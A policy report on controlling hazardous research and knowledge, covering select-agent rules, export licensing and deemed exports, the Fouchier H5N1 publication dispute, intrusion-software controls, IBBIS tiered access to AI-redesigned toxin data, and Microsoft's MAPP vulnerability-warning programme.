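Dias and colleagues summarise this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on listed agents. But *Klebsiella* papers became more expensive too. If that rise reflects costs common to all such research, the increase specific to listed agents is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola. This correction is rough because it relies on a single bacterium for comparison.

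The laws' effects are also hard to separate from those of other changes after the letters. The government sharply increased biodefence funding, which can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because new teams take years to publish and some of the money goes to buildings or drug development. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the type of research, the price of laboratory animals, the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories, or universities increasingly charging salaries to grants. The study is therefore good evidence that papers became more expensive, but much weaker evidence of how much the rules contributed.

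Researchers' accounts suggest that the rules hindered research. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that research money was going on guards, cameras and walls, and that some scientists reported that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at Fort Detrick, recalled needing about a month to get into the highest-containment laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months to get into a lower-level laboratory to start training. Her institute also had to follow stricter Army rules, so other laboratories may have been quicker.

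The effect on work with foreign scientists is less clear. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited it, but the study found that joint papers by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They declined for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is presumably the anthrax work the rules affected least. Researchers did tell the interviewers that sending samples abroad had become slow and tedious.

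In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. People who had left the field over the rules would probably have answered differently. In an earlier survey, about 40% of respondents said they had spent research funds on the security upgrades the rules required.

### Destroyed collections

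A laboratory that did not want to register could give away its samples or destroy them. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, two microbiologists, suggested that many curators destroyed their collections when the rules came in. That would be a loss to defenders, because old samples help scientists trace outbreaks and see how pathogens have changed.

The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Morse, who works for the CDC, points out that some collections already lacked stable funding and that the programme tried to place unwanted ones elsewhere. In the best-known case, Iowa State University destroyed a decades-old anthrax collection in October 2001, after the FBI raised no objection. Some scientists later complained that the samples might have helped to trace the spores in the anthrax letters. But the university acted before the registration law existed, and mainly out of concern for security,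 so the case is not evidence of what registration did.

The new penalties gave people a reason not to keep old material. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. Nobody knows how many curators concluded that it was safer to destroy everything. *Opportunity cost case studies BSAT regulations and DURC policies* (2018) found little or no quantitative data on indirect effects such as lost staff and knowledge.

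### The exemption for diagnostic laboratories

A hospital laboratory cannot know before testing a patient's blood sample whether it contains a listed bacterium. If laboratories had to register first, most hospitals could not diagnose these diseases. The rules therefore let unregistered laboratories test specimens. When they identify a listed agent, they must notify the programme and then destroy the sample, send it to a registered laboratory, or register to keep it.

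Registered and unregistered laboratories reported 1,484 identifications from diagnosis or verification in 2024. Unregistered laboratories made 23% of the reports to the CDC and 44% of the reports to the Department of Agriculture. The exemption thus gives the government a wide network for spotting outbreaks, including deliberate ones, without vetting everyone in it.

These laboratories also have more accidental exposures, because staff may open a sample on an ordinary bench before anyone suspects what it contains. In 2024, unregistered organisations filed 190 of the 273 reports of releases, which include exposures of staff inside a laboratory. They also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. None of them fell ill. Better training in handling unidentified specimens would probably do more good than requiring registration, which would not have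 kept the samples out of hospitals because sick patients arrive either way.

### Removing *Brucella* from the list

In January 2025 the government went further and took three species of *Brucella* bacteria off the list. They cause brucellosis, a fever that people usually catch from infected animals or unpasteurised milk. Until then, laboratories had registered them with the CDC more often than any other agents. Laboratories identified them in 229 human specimens in 2024.

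One argument for removal was that the danger did not justify the controls. Brucellosis seldom kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics usually cure it. Animals in the United States carry the bacteria, so restricting access to laboratory stocks offers limited protection. Morse makes the same point about listed agents that occur in nature.

The other part was the burden on people trying to control the disease. Elk and bison around Yellowstone National Park carry brucellosis and can pass it to cattle. Researchers who wanted to test better vaccines on these large animals had to follow the security rules for listed agents and work in expensive facilities with little space. The listing slowed work on a disease that was already costing ranchers money.

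In 2009 a federal biosecurity advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. The 2010 order that created Tier 1, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. But Tier 1 added stricter rules for the most dangerous agents and no lighter ones for the least dangerous, and *Brucella* stayed under the ordinary rules for another 14 years.

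Removal ends the registration requirement and the FBI check, so an Iranian researcher with a valid visa can now join a *Brucella* vaccine project. The government also loses most of its leverage over laboratories that work only with *Brucella*, which now answer mainly to their funders and their own safety committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found that, outside this programme, there is no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties.

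## Export licences and the rule on sharing technology with foreign nationals

Export law is stricter than the pathogen rules, which leave scientists free to tell anyone what they know. It requires a government licence to send some unpublished technical knowledge to certain countries, as it does for some machine parts. In the United States, a company may also need a licence to share that knowledge with a foreign employee in its own office.

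### How officials decide on a licence

The Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use goods, software and technology, which here means the information someone needs to develop, make or use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. Exporters first work out for themselves whether they need a licence, which depends on four things:

- **Item.** A control list describes products by their technical features and gives the reason for controlling each one, such as national security.
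- **Destination.** A chart shows which countries require a licence for that reason.
- **End user.** BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that may need a licence even for ordinary items.
- **End use.** An item meant for a missile or biological weapons programme can need a licence even if it is not on the control list.

Listed companies can get around the licence requirement by buying through subsidiaries that aren't on the list. In September 2025 BIS therefore extended the requirement to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. This rule added tens of thousands of parties, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). BIS suspended the rule within weeks, during trade talks with China.

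The exporter applies to BIS, and GAO lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and State as additional reviewers. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that these departments have 30 days to make a recommendation and disagreements go to one committee and then, if necessary, to another. By law, officials must decide the case or refer it to the President within 90 days. They can attach conditions to a licence, such as a ban on passing the item to anyone else.

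Unlike a security clearance, which covers a person, an export licence covers a particular transaction. Officials consider what the recipient wants the item for, so licensing includes something like the need-to-know rule.

### One laboratory, three nationalities

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export. It counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a release can happen. The rule does not apply to US citizens, including naturalised ones, or to permanent residents. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* also exempts "protected individuals", who include refugees.

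Suppose a small company in Ohio is designing an infrared camera. It needs a licence to send its unpublished design notes to China or Iran, but not to France. Its four employees are citizens of three countries.

| Member of staff | Country that counts | Licence needed to show them the notes? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer from China, now a US citizen | None | No |
| French technician on a work visa | France | No |
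| Chinese researcher on a work visa | China | Yes |
| Analyst from Iran, now a French citizen, on a work visa | France | No |

The engineer and the researcher may have the same training and equally close relatives in China, but only the researcher needs a licence. Until the licence arrives, the company must keep the notes from her and leave her out of meetings about them. She can still use the camera's software, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

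If the camera were for a military drone, the stricter arms regulations would apply. Those regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, count every citizenship a person has ever held, so they would also treat the analyst as Iranian.

The company has to consider these rules before it hires anyone from abroad. *Deemed Export*, a staff guide from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation, says that a US visa form requires employers to certify whether the person they are hiring will need an export licence. A small employer must therefore classify its own technology or pay someone to do it.

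The government sometimes waives the rule. Since October 2022, companies have not needed a licence to share some controlled technology for advanced chips with Chinese nationals in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions keep most academic work outside the regulations. BIS revised both in 2016, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The first covers published information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, and manuscripts sent to a journal for publication. The second covers the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish its results and the researchers have accepted no secrecy for commercial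 or national security reasons.

Both exclusions depend on openness, which is a problem for anyone who wants to share something hazardous only with people they trust. A scientist may need no licence to post a method online, but may need a separate licence for each foreign colleague they send it to privately.

A closed AI model does not fit either exclusion well, because the company keeps the weights secret, has no plan to publish them, and does its research under commercial secrecy. The model needs a licence only if the weights also match an entry on the control list or fall under an end-user or end-use rule. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have added an entry for the most capable closed models, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that BIS planned to rescind it formally by the end of September 2026.

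If a hosted model repeats a textbook, its answer contains published information, but if it works out an unpublished design for controlled equipment, the answer might count as controlled technology. It is unclear who would have to check. These questions became more pressing in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two Claude models.

### The conviction of John Reece Roth

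Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. Air Force OSI's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes his conviction as the first for a deemed export. He was working for a company that had an Air Force contract to use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of drones. Because the drones were military, prosecutors charged him under the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the stricter arms regulations.

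According to *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), the Sixth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, Roth signed a contract acknowledging that the work was export-controlled. He then brought in a Chinese graduate student, who was meant to work without the controlled data but eventually received it in weekly reports. When Roth wanted an Iranian student to take over, the university's export control officer told him the data was controlled and warned him not to take any to China. Roth went to China in May 2006 with a printed report and more files on a flash drive and laptop. Nobody opened the files there, but he had the Chinese student send him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

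Roth told the university that the subject was already public. He had published on the underlying physics, but the project's own data were unpublished and the contract restricted them. The jury convicted him on 17 counts, and he received four years in prison. On appeal, he also argued that the data were not yet military, since a later test would use a commercial aircraft. The judges replied that the controls cover every stage of a project meant to produce a military drone.

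The case gives researchers little reason to fear prison for an honest mistake. Prosecutors had to show that Roth knew he was breaking the law, which the officer's warnings made much easier. They did not have to show that he knew his data were on the government's list of arms. Honest mistakes can still lead to civil fines. The case is also weak evidence that the rule stops spies, because it depended on what Roth knew and disclosed, not on what the students intended.

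### Ron Fouchier's licence to publish

In April 2012 the Dutch government required Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, to get an export licence before sending a revised manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. His team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The paper had already caused a dispute in the United States over whether to print it in full, as Fouchier wanted.

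Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, calls this the first such demand in Europe. The virus was on the European Union's control list, and the EU's rules also covered emailing related technology to another continent. Dutch officials saw an export licence as their only legal tool, according to 2015 meeting slides hosted by UNODA (2021). Fouchier faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he went ahead without a licence. He first planned to do so anyway, but then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April.

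The attempt to limit distribution had itself triggered export controls, so scientists could no longer freely share the work with colleagues abroad while publication was on hold. WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that foreign experts advising on the papers could read the new versions only after the US and Dutch governments had issued special licences, and then only as paper copies they had to return. Any scheme that sends hazardous research only to vetted foreign scientists could run into the same problem.

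Fouchier's side then challenged the licence requirement in court, relying on EU exemptions for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the paper went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as a sign that the work was new. It also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

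On that reading, the public-domain exemption would rarely help a scientist who wants to publish a new result. The US exclusion is broader on this point because it covers manuscripts submitted for publication.

An appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in mid-2015, because Fouchier had received his licence and there was nothing left to remedy. The court did not decide whether his work counted as basic research or whether the government could demand a licence. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, who had advised on Dutch biosecurity policy, said the common view was that scientists still had to apply. To test the rule, a scientist would have to refuse to apply or wait for officials to reject an application, and either could delay a paper for years.

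Enemark objects that the government could only allow publication in full or forbid it. He proposes a licence for "targeted export" that would let scientists send the complete findings to a list of named recipients. This would make selective sharing lawful, but someone would still have to choose the recipients, and could easily leave out a capable scientist whom nobody on the project knows. Enemark concedes that sharing findings this way would do less for the authors' careers than a journal article.

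### The control on intrusion software

Computer security researchers ran into a similar problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of arms and dual-use items, which each member writes into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, members added controls related to intrusion software, which is, roughly, software designed to get past a computer's protections to take or change data, or to make the computer run someone else's instructions.

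The members controlled the products that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. People who report flaws worried mainly about the control on technology.

Suppose the hospital analyst finds a new flaw in her records software, made by a German company. She writes to the company explaining how an attacker could get past the protections, and attaches a short program to prove it. A spyware company would want the same information. Under the 2013 wording, her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might need a licence to send it to the people who could fix the flaw. She would not need a licence to post it online, where attackers could also read it, because it would then be published information.

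In May 2015 BIS proposed rules that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. Officials would generally have refused licences for products able to exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. Google objected that it would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, partly because its own security staff work in many countries and hold many nationalities. After more than 200 comments, most of them critical, BIS dropped the draft and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate.

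The uncertainty had already led HP to withdraw as sponsor of a 2015 hacking contest in Japan, where researchers were to demonstrate new flaws so that companies could fix them. The organiser told Ars Technica that HP's lawyers had spent over $1 million studying the Wassenaar rules. The figure is second-hand, but few small security companies could spend even a tenth of that on legal advice.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". These terms cover sharing information with those responsible for fixing a flaw, dealing with an attack or coordinating the work. The analyst can now write to the German company without a licence. Two researchers in different countries may still need one to compare methods of attack privately if nobody with those responsibilities is involved.

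BIS did not bring the control into force until March 2022. It also created an exception that lets exporters send many cybersecurity items without applying for a licence. eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* divides recipients by country and by whether they are part of a government.

| Recipient | Can they receive intrusion tools under the exception? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the tightest controls, such as Iran, and its nationals elsewhere | No |
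| A government body in a country of concern, such as China | No, apart from some police and incident-response work in a few friendlier places |
| A bank, insurer, hospital or US-owned subsidiary in China | Yes |
| Any other private recipient in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A Chinese national working for a private employer in the United States | Yes |
| A private recipient in most other countries | Yes |

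A hospital in Shanghai can thus receive a testing tool that an independent security researcher in the same city cannot. The exporter also has to find out who counts as government, a term that includes people acting on a government's behalf, state-run research institutes, and utilities in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. According to DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), the exception depends so much on the facts of each case that it would help only a narrow set of exporters.

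The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. That permission distinguishes the hospital analyst from the extortionist, and the law leaves the exporter to judge whether a user has it.

### Penalties and delays

The strongest argument for licensing is that officials can enforce it. An exporter who lies to BIS can go to prison, while a scientist who breaks a promise to a journal may lose only her reputation. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 65 convictions from its investigations. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

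These totals are little help in judging how well licensing protects knowledge. The convictions include a drug-trafficking case and one connected with stolen cars. One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. BIS also carried out 1,840 checks on end users abroad, nearly all of them after delivery. An inspector can confirm that a machine is where the licence requires it to be, but can't confirm what an engineer has done with a design she has read.

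Some evidence suggests that officials follow the rules. The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of the 17,801 licences that BIS approved for exports to China between October 2017 and September 2022, and found none that broke the regulations. But a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of 2%, and the wrong person can still benefit from a licence that complies with every rule.

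Licensing has also become slower. In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). In 2025 it processed about 30,500 in an average of 62 days. BIS points out that this is well under the 90-day limit and that the government was shut down for 43 days that year. The shutdown can't explain most of the increase, because the average had already reached 60 days in 2024.

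The average also excludes pending applications. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents companies trading with China, reports that some had been pending for one to two years. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports of routine applications held indefinitely, despite the 90-day limit. Neither source is neutral, since the council lobbies for its members and the letter attacks BIS's leadership, but BIS's average does not contradict them.

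Britain seems to be faster. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that officials closed 66% of standard applications in the new licensing system within 20 working days in early 2026, and 92% within 60. The comparison is rough because the two countries count differently and license different goods. Even 20 working days would be too long to wait before reporting a flaw that criminals are already using, which is a good reason to exempt such reports from licensing.

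Good figures on what the rules cost small institutions are hard to find. BIS answered over 35,000 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, so some help is free. But the company in Ohio still has to classify its camera, apply for the Chinese researcher's licence and keep her away from the notes for perhaps two months. It could avoid this by hiring a second French technician instead, and the decision would not appear in any licensing statistics.

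## Two attempts to share hazardous research only with those who need it

Months before Dutch officials demanded an export licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, advisers to the US government tried to keep its most sensitive details out of print and have them shared only with scientists and health officials who needed them. Nobody set up a way to do this, and the paper appeared in full. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers withheld parts of a paper on DNA screening, and a non-profit organisation now decides who may see them.

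### Two bird flu papers without the details

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed Fouchier's manuscript and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who had also made H5N1 spread between ferrets. Flu researchers often study ferrets in place of people. Most people who catch H5N1 get it from infected birds. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Report on technical consultation on H5N1 research issues* states that about 60% of people known to have caught it had died, though mild cases often go unrecorded.

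NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the board's reasoning. The main result was important to health officials because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, but the details could also help someone make such a virus. In December 2011 the board therefore recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that someone could directly misuse. The government would arrange access to those details for people with a legitimate need.

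The board never drew up a list of these people. Its later report describes them only as "certain researchers and public health officials around the world". That could include a laboratory in Hanoi that tests poultry for dangerous strains as well as a vaccine developer in Boston. In December, Fouchier told the New York Times that the list would include well over 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts, and he doubted that so many people could keep a secret.

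It was also unclear who would approve individual readers, since no office existed to vet them. The board's advice went to the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary, and then to the rest of the government for consultation, according to a press statement from NSABB (2012). Those officials could decide whether to ask for cuts. *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to cut the papers, but only if the government developed a way to share the missing parts, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

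### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting of 22 people on 16 and 17 February 2012. The Medical Xpress article *Health experts, scientists to discuss bird flu studies* (2012) lists the two research teams, the network of flu laboratories and the two journals among those invited. WHO later said that funders and the countries that had supplied the viruses also took part.

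Participants at a WHO meeting on H5N1 research agreed that delaying the two papers would be better than publishing partial versions, dvm360's *WHO* (2012) reports. The journals would eventually print both in full, but only after security assessments. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), the participants considered H5N1 research critical to reducing the danger of a pandemic and thought health laboratories needed these findings urgently. They did not believe anyone could quickly create and regulate a system for sharing the details, given the national and international issues involved, but they accepted that a future case might need one.

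The appeal to urgency is a little awkward, since the same meeting postponed publication and extended a pause in the research. Fouchier's paper appeared four months later. Four months might have been enough time to send the details to a few dozen laboratories, but probably not to agree on rules for sharing them with everyone who had a claim to them.

Some of the strongest claims came from the countries where the viruses originated. Fouchier had started with a virus from Indonesia, and Kawaoka had used part of one from Vietnam. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO's members settled the dispute only in May 2011, when they adopted a framework for countries to share flu samples and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. On 30 December, days after the plan to cut the papers became public, WHO warned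 that the H5N1 research could undermine this framework (statement listed in National Academies' *Appendix B*, 2013). If the plan had gone ahead, an Indonesian laboratory might have had to ask the US government for results obtained with an Indonesian virus.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, said in CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* that WHO's interest in protecting this agreement and the large number of scientists at the meeting would both weigh against restrictions. If he was right, a group with more security specialists might have tried harder to make selective sharing work, although it would have had no more time.

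### The board's change of advice

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. Members questioned the authors and considered unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, along with classified security information. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend releasing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points.

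The majority concluded that Fouchier's mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. His revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The six dissenters thought the altered viruses appeared as harmful as the natural strain they came from, and that someone could misuse the details in the near term. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with milder strains.

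The majority and the dissenters also disagreed about how useful the details were to defenders. The majority expected laboratories could look for the mutations in birds and people, and officials could use the results when choosing vaccines to stockpile. The dissenters replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, so looking for these mutations could distract laboratories from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. If the dissenters were right, very few people urgently needed the details, and a restricted list would have been easier to manage.

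The majority also feared that foreign governments would think the United States was withholding information that could protect their people, and might then cooperate less on pandemic flu. This concern would have applied even if the details had been more dangerous.

Despite the reversal, all the board's members, including the dissenters, saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with those who needed them, and the board urged the government to develop one quickly. It also advised Fouchier not to add any information that would help someone build a highly dangerous airborne virus. The government accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

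### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

The 2025 case began with a weakness in how companies screen DNA orders. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which compare each order with known hazardous sequences. AI protein-design tools can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its predicted shape stays much the same.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used such tools to generate thousands of versions of the poison ricin as a case study for a workshop. Nearly all passed screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025). A White House biosecurity official who had read Horvitz and Wittmann's paper advised them not to distribute it.

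The researchers told the companies that could fix the problem before telling the public, as security researchers often do with a software flaw. Wittmann told a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. The team then ran a larger test on 62 toxins and ten viral proteins, reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that updated software caught more of the variants that seemed most likely to work, but still missed a small fraction of the more than 75,000 the team generated. The team told the wider industry around July 2024 and released a cautious preprint that December.

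The variants' danger is uncertain because the team judged them by computer predictions and did not make any of the proteins. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on harmless proteins and concluded that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it still worked and evaded screening. The withheld data may therefore be less useful to an attacker than the researchers first feared, though better design tools could make the same approach more dangerous.

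### How IBBIS decides who gets the data

When the team submitted its manuscript to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the details it had left out. Some outside experts urged full release, while others warned that any release could help attackers. The researchers eventually gave the sensitive files to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva that also provides free software for screening DNA orders. IBBIS was only about a year old, having launched in 2024, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

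Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, describes three kinds of restricted material.

| Restricted material | How it might help an attacker |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Saves them from generating their own |
| The sequences with their screening results | Also tells them which ones the software missed |
| The code | Gives them the design process ready to run |

The researchers decided what belonged there by asking how much easier each item would make an attack for someone who could already download the open-source tools. This let them publish much that they had cut from the preprint. Alexanian said that signatories of the responsible biodesign commitments, a pledge drawn up by protein-design scientists, found even the preprint more convincing than earlier papers on AI's biosecurity risks because it contained data.

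Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Those it approves sign an agreement that includes a duty not to disclose the material, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains. The committee presumes that most applicants should get access and looks for reasons to refuse, much as DNA companies do with their customers. US clearance officials, by contrast, must resolve doubts against the applicant. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one. This gives independent researchers a chance of access, but the committee must still decide what counts as a good explanation. Anyone it turns down receives the reasons and can dispute them.

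Microsoft funds the service through an endowment meant to pay for storage, distribution and review permanently. It has not said how large the endowment is. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Most access regimes have no plan for ending restrictions. Once IBBIS has sent a file, though, it can rely only on the recipient's promise.

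IBBIS also has ties to the researchers whose data it controls. Alexanian co-wrote the *Science* paper, and the company that led the research pays for the service. A scientist who suspects that the study exaggerated the danger must ask IBBIS for the data to check it. There is no evidence that IBBIS has turned away critics, but outsiders cannot rule it out, because IBBIS does not appear to have published how many requests it has granted or refused.

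Those figures would be useful but not conclusive evidence of how well the checks work. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the study, told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. If attackers are as rare among IBBIS's applicants, nearly everyone it refuses will be honest. But a file of toxin designs that evade screening may attract more malicious applicants than a DNA order form does, and a careful attacker could still pass the checks.

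Microsoft believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information. An earlier team that used AI to design molecules resembling nerve agents had withheld the structures. The hazardous data from a second paper are also available only through IBBIS. That paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), found that two of four screening tools could reliably detect redesigned sequences broken into pieces as short as 50 DNA letters. But largely the same team wrote it, and Alexanian was again a co-author, so it does not show that unconnected researchers would trust IBBIS with their own work.

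### Why the second attempt got further

Much of the difference lies in what defenders needed. A DNA company could install the improved screening software without seeing the redesigned toxins, and everyone else could learn from the *Science* paper what had gone wrong and how well the fix worked. The laboratory in Hanoi would have learned from the cut version of Fouchier's paper that H5N1 could become airborne, but not which mutations to look for.

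Fewer people also had a claim to the withheld files than in 2012. The DNA companies' main consortium has just over 40 members in ten countries, and some of the firms with the most use for the data had helped produce it. In 2012 the potential recipients included health ministries, some in countries that had supplied the viruses. A committee can reject a graduate student's request with little consequence, but if it had rejected Indonesia's, the country might have withheld future flu samples.

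The Microsoft team could take its time because the main screening systems already had the fix. Wittmann recalled that the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to release and how. The participants in Geneva had two days. Even a well-prepared custodian could not have given them a fix for the virus, so each month spent on access rules would have left some health laboratories without the details.

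Still, a trusted custodian would have helped. The board's plan depended on the US government, which had no system for sharing the details and whose motives other countries might doubt. An independent body with a tested application form could have started with the flu laboratories that WHO already worked with. It would then have had to make harder decisions than any that IBBIS is known to have made, such as whether to trust a government laboratory in a country suspected of developing biological weapons.

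The law was also an obstacle. NSABB noted that many of the questions about controlled sharing were legal, and one soon arose when the Dutch demanded an export licence. IBBIS may face the same question, since its restricted files are unpublished and many of the toxins in the study are under export controls. Microsoft's account of the scheme does not mention licences for foreign applicants. The committee could therefore approve a scientist who cannot legally receive the files.

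The restrictions may also become easier to get around. The team built its design process from open-source tools, so withholding the code mainly makes more work for an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that safeguards on closed biological tools could weaken if AI agents learn to reconstruct them from limited public information. Someone IBBIS had refused could then ask an agent to rebuild the code from the published paper.

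## Early warning of software flaws for selected companies

Software companies often warn selected outsiders about a flaw before they announce it, and call the period of secrecy an embargo. The Microsoft team followed this custom when it told DNA companies about the gap in their screening.

Details of a software flaw are most valuable before everyone has installed a fix. Until then, attackers can use them to break into computers that run the flawed software, and defenders can use them to recognise and block the attacks.

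Releasing the fix can make things worse at first, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, attackers can now turn a flaw into a working attack within hours, while 38% of critical exposures from its monthly updates stay unpatched for more than five days. This gap is real, although the announcement advertises a product for it. The hospital analyst, for example, has to wait for a night when she can take the records server offline.

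Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Makers of antivirus software used to take each update apart to find the flaw, while attackers did the same. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed Microsoft's early-warning programme, wrote that the antivirus makers' protection used to arrive hours or days after the update. With advance details, it was usually ready at the same time. The analyst's antivirus software could then block attacks until the fix was installed on the server.

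The argument for telling only a few companies about a flaw is that each one protects all its customers, so a few dozen might protect millions of people without revealing the flaw to them. Van Horenbeeck gives no figures for attacks prevented, but the argument is plausible for flaws that antivirus software can recognise.

### Who can join Microsoft's programme

Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008. By April 2021 it had 81 members, according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral. Members pay nothing and receive a technical description of each flaw, instructions for detecting attacks and sometimes a proof of concept (a file or piece of code that triggers the flaw) for testing their products.

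Microsoft's current rules for the four-tier programme require applicants to sell security products or services that protect Microsoft's customers. Applicants must also write their own protections, show they can keep the data safe, and disclose any duty to report flaws to someone else.

| Tier | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies that a law or policy obliges to disclose flaws |
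| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such obligation |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and have no such obligation |
| Validate | Sometimes weeks, as Bloomberg reported in 2021 | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

The rules contradict themselves on whether new members with no obligation to disclose flaws start with six hours' notice or 24.

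Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not release their protection against a flaw before Microsoft releases the fix. Ten days after each update, they must report how useful the data was, and after 30 days they must report which flaws they protected against. Microsoft can suspend members that don't meet these requirements. The reports give it a check on whether members use the information for its intended purpose, which most regimes based on need to know lack.

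The criteria favour companies with many customers. Microsoft's *Security through collaboration*, written when the programme began, said members had to protect "a large number of customers". The current list has no such requirement, but *MAPP Criteria* says Microsoft wants to protect a broad range of customers and decides on membership at its sole discretion. A small security company can't tell from the criteria whether it is big enough to qualify.

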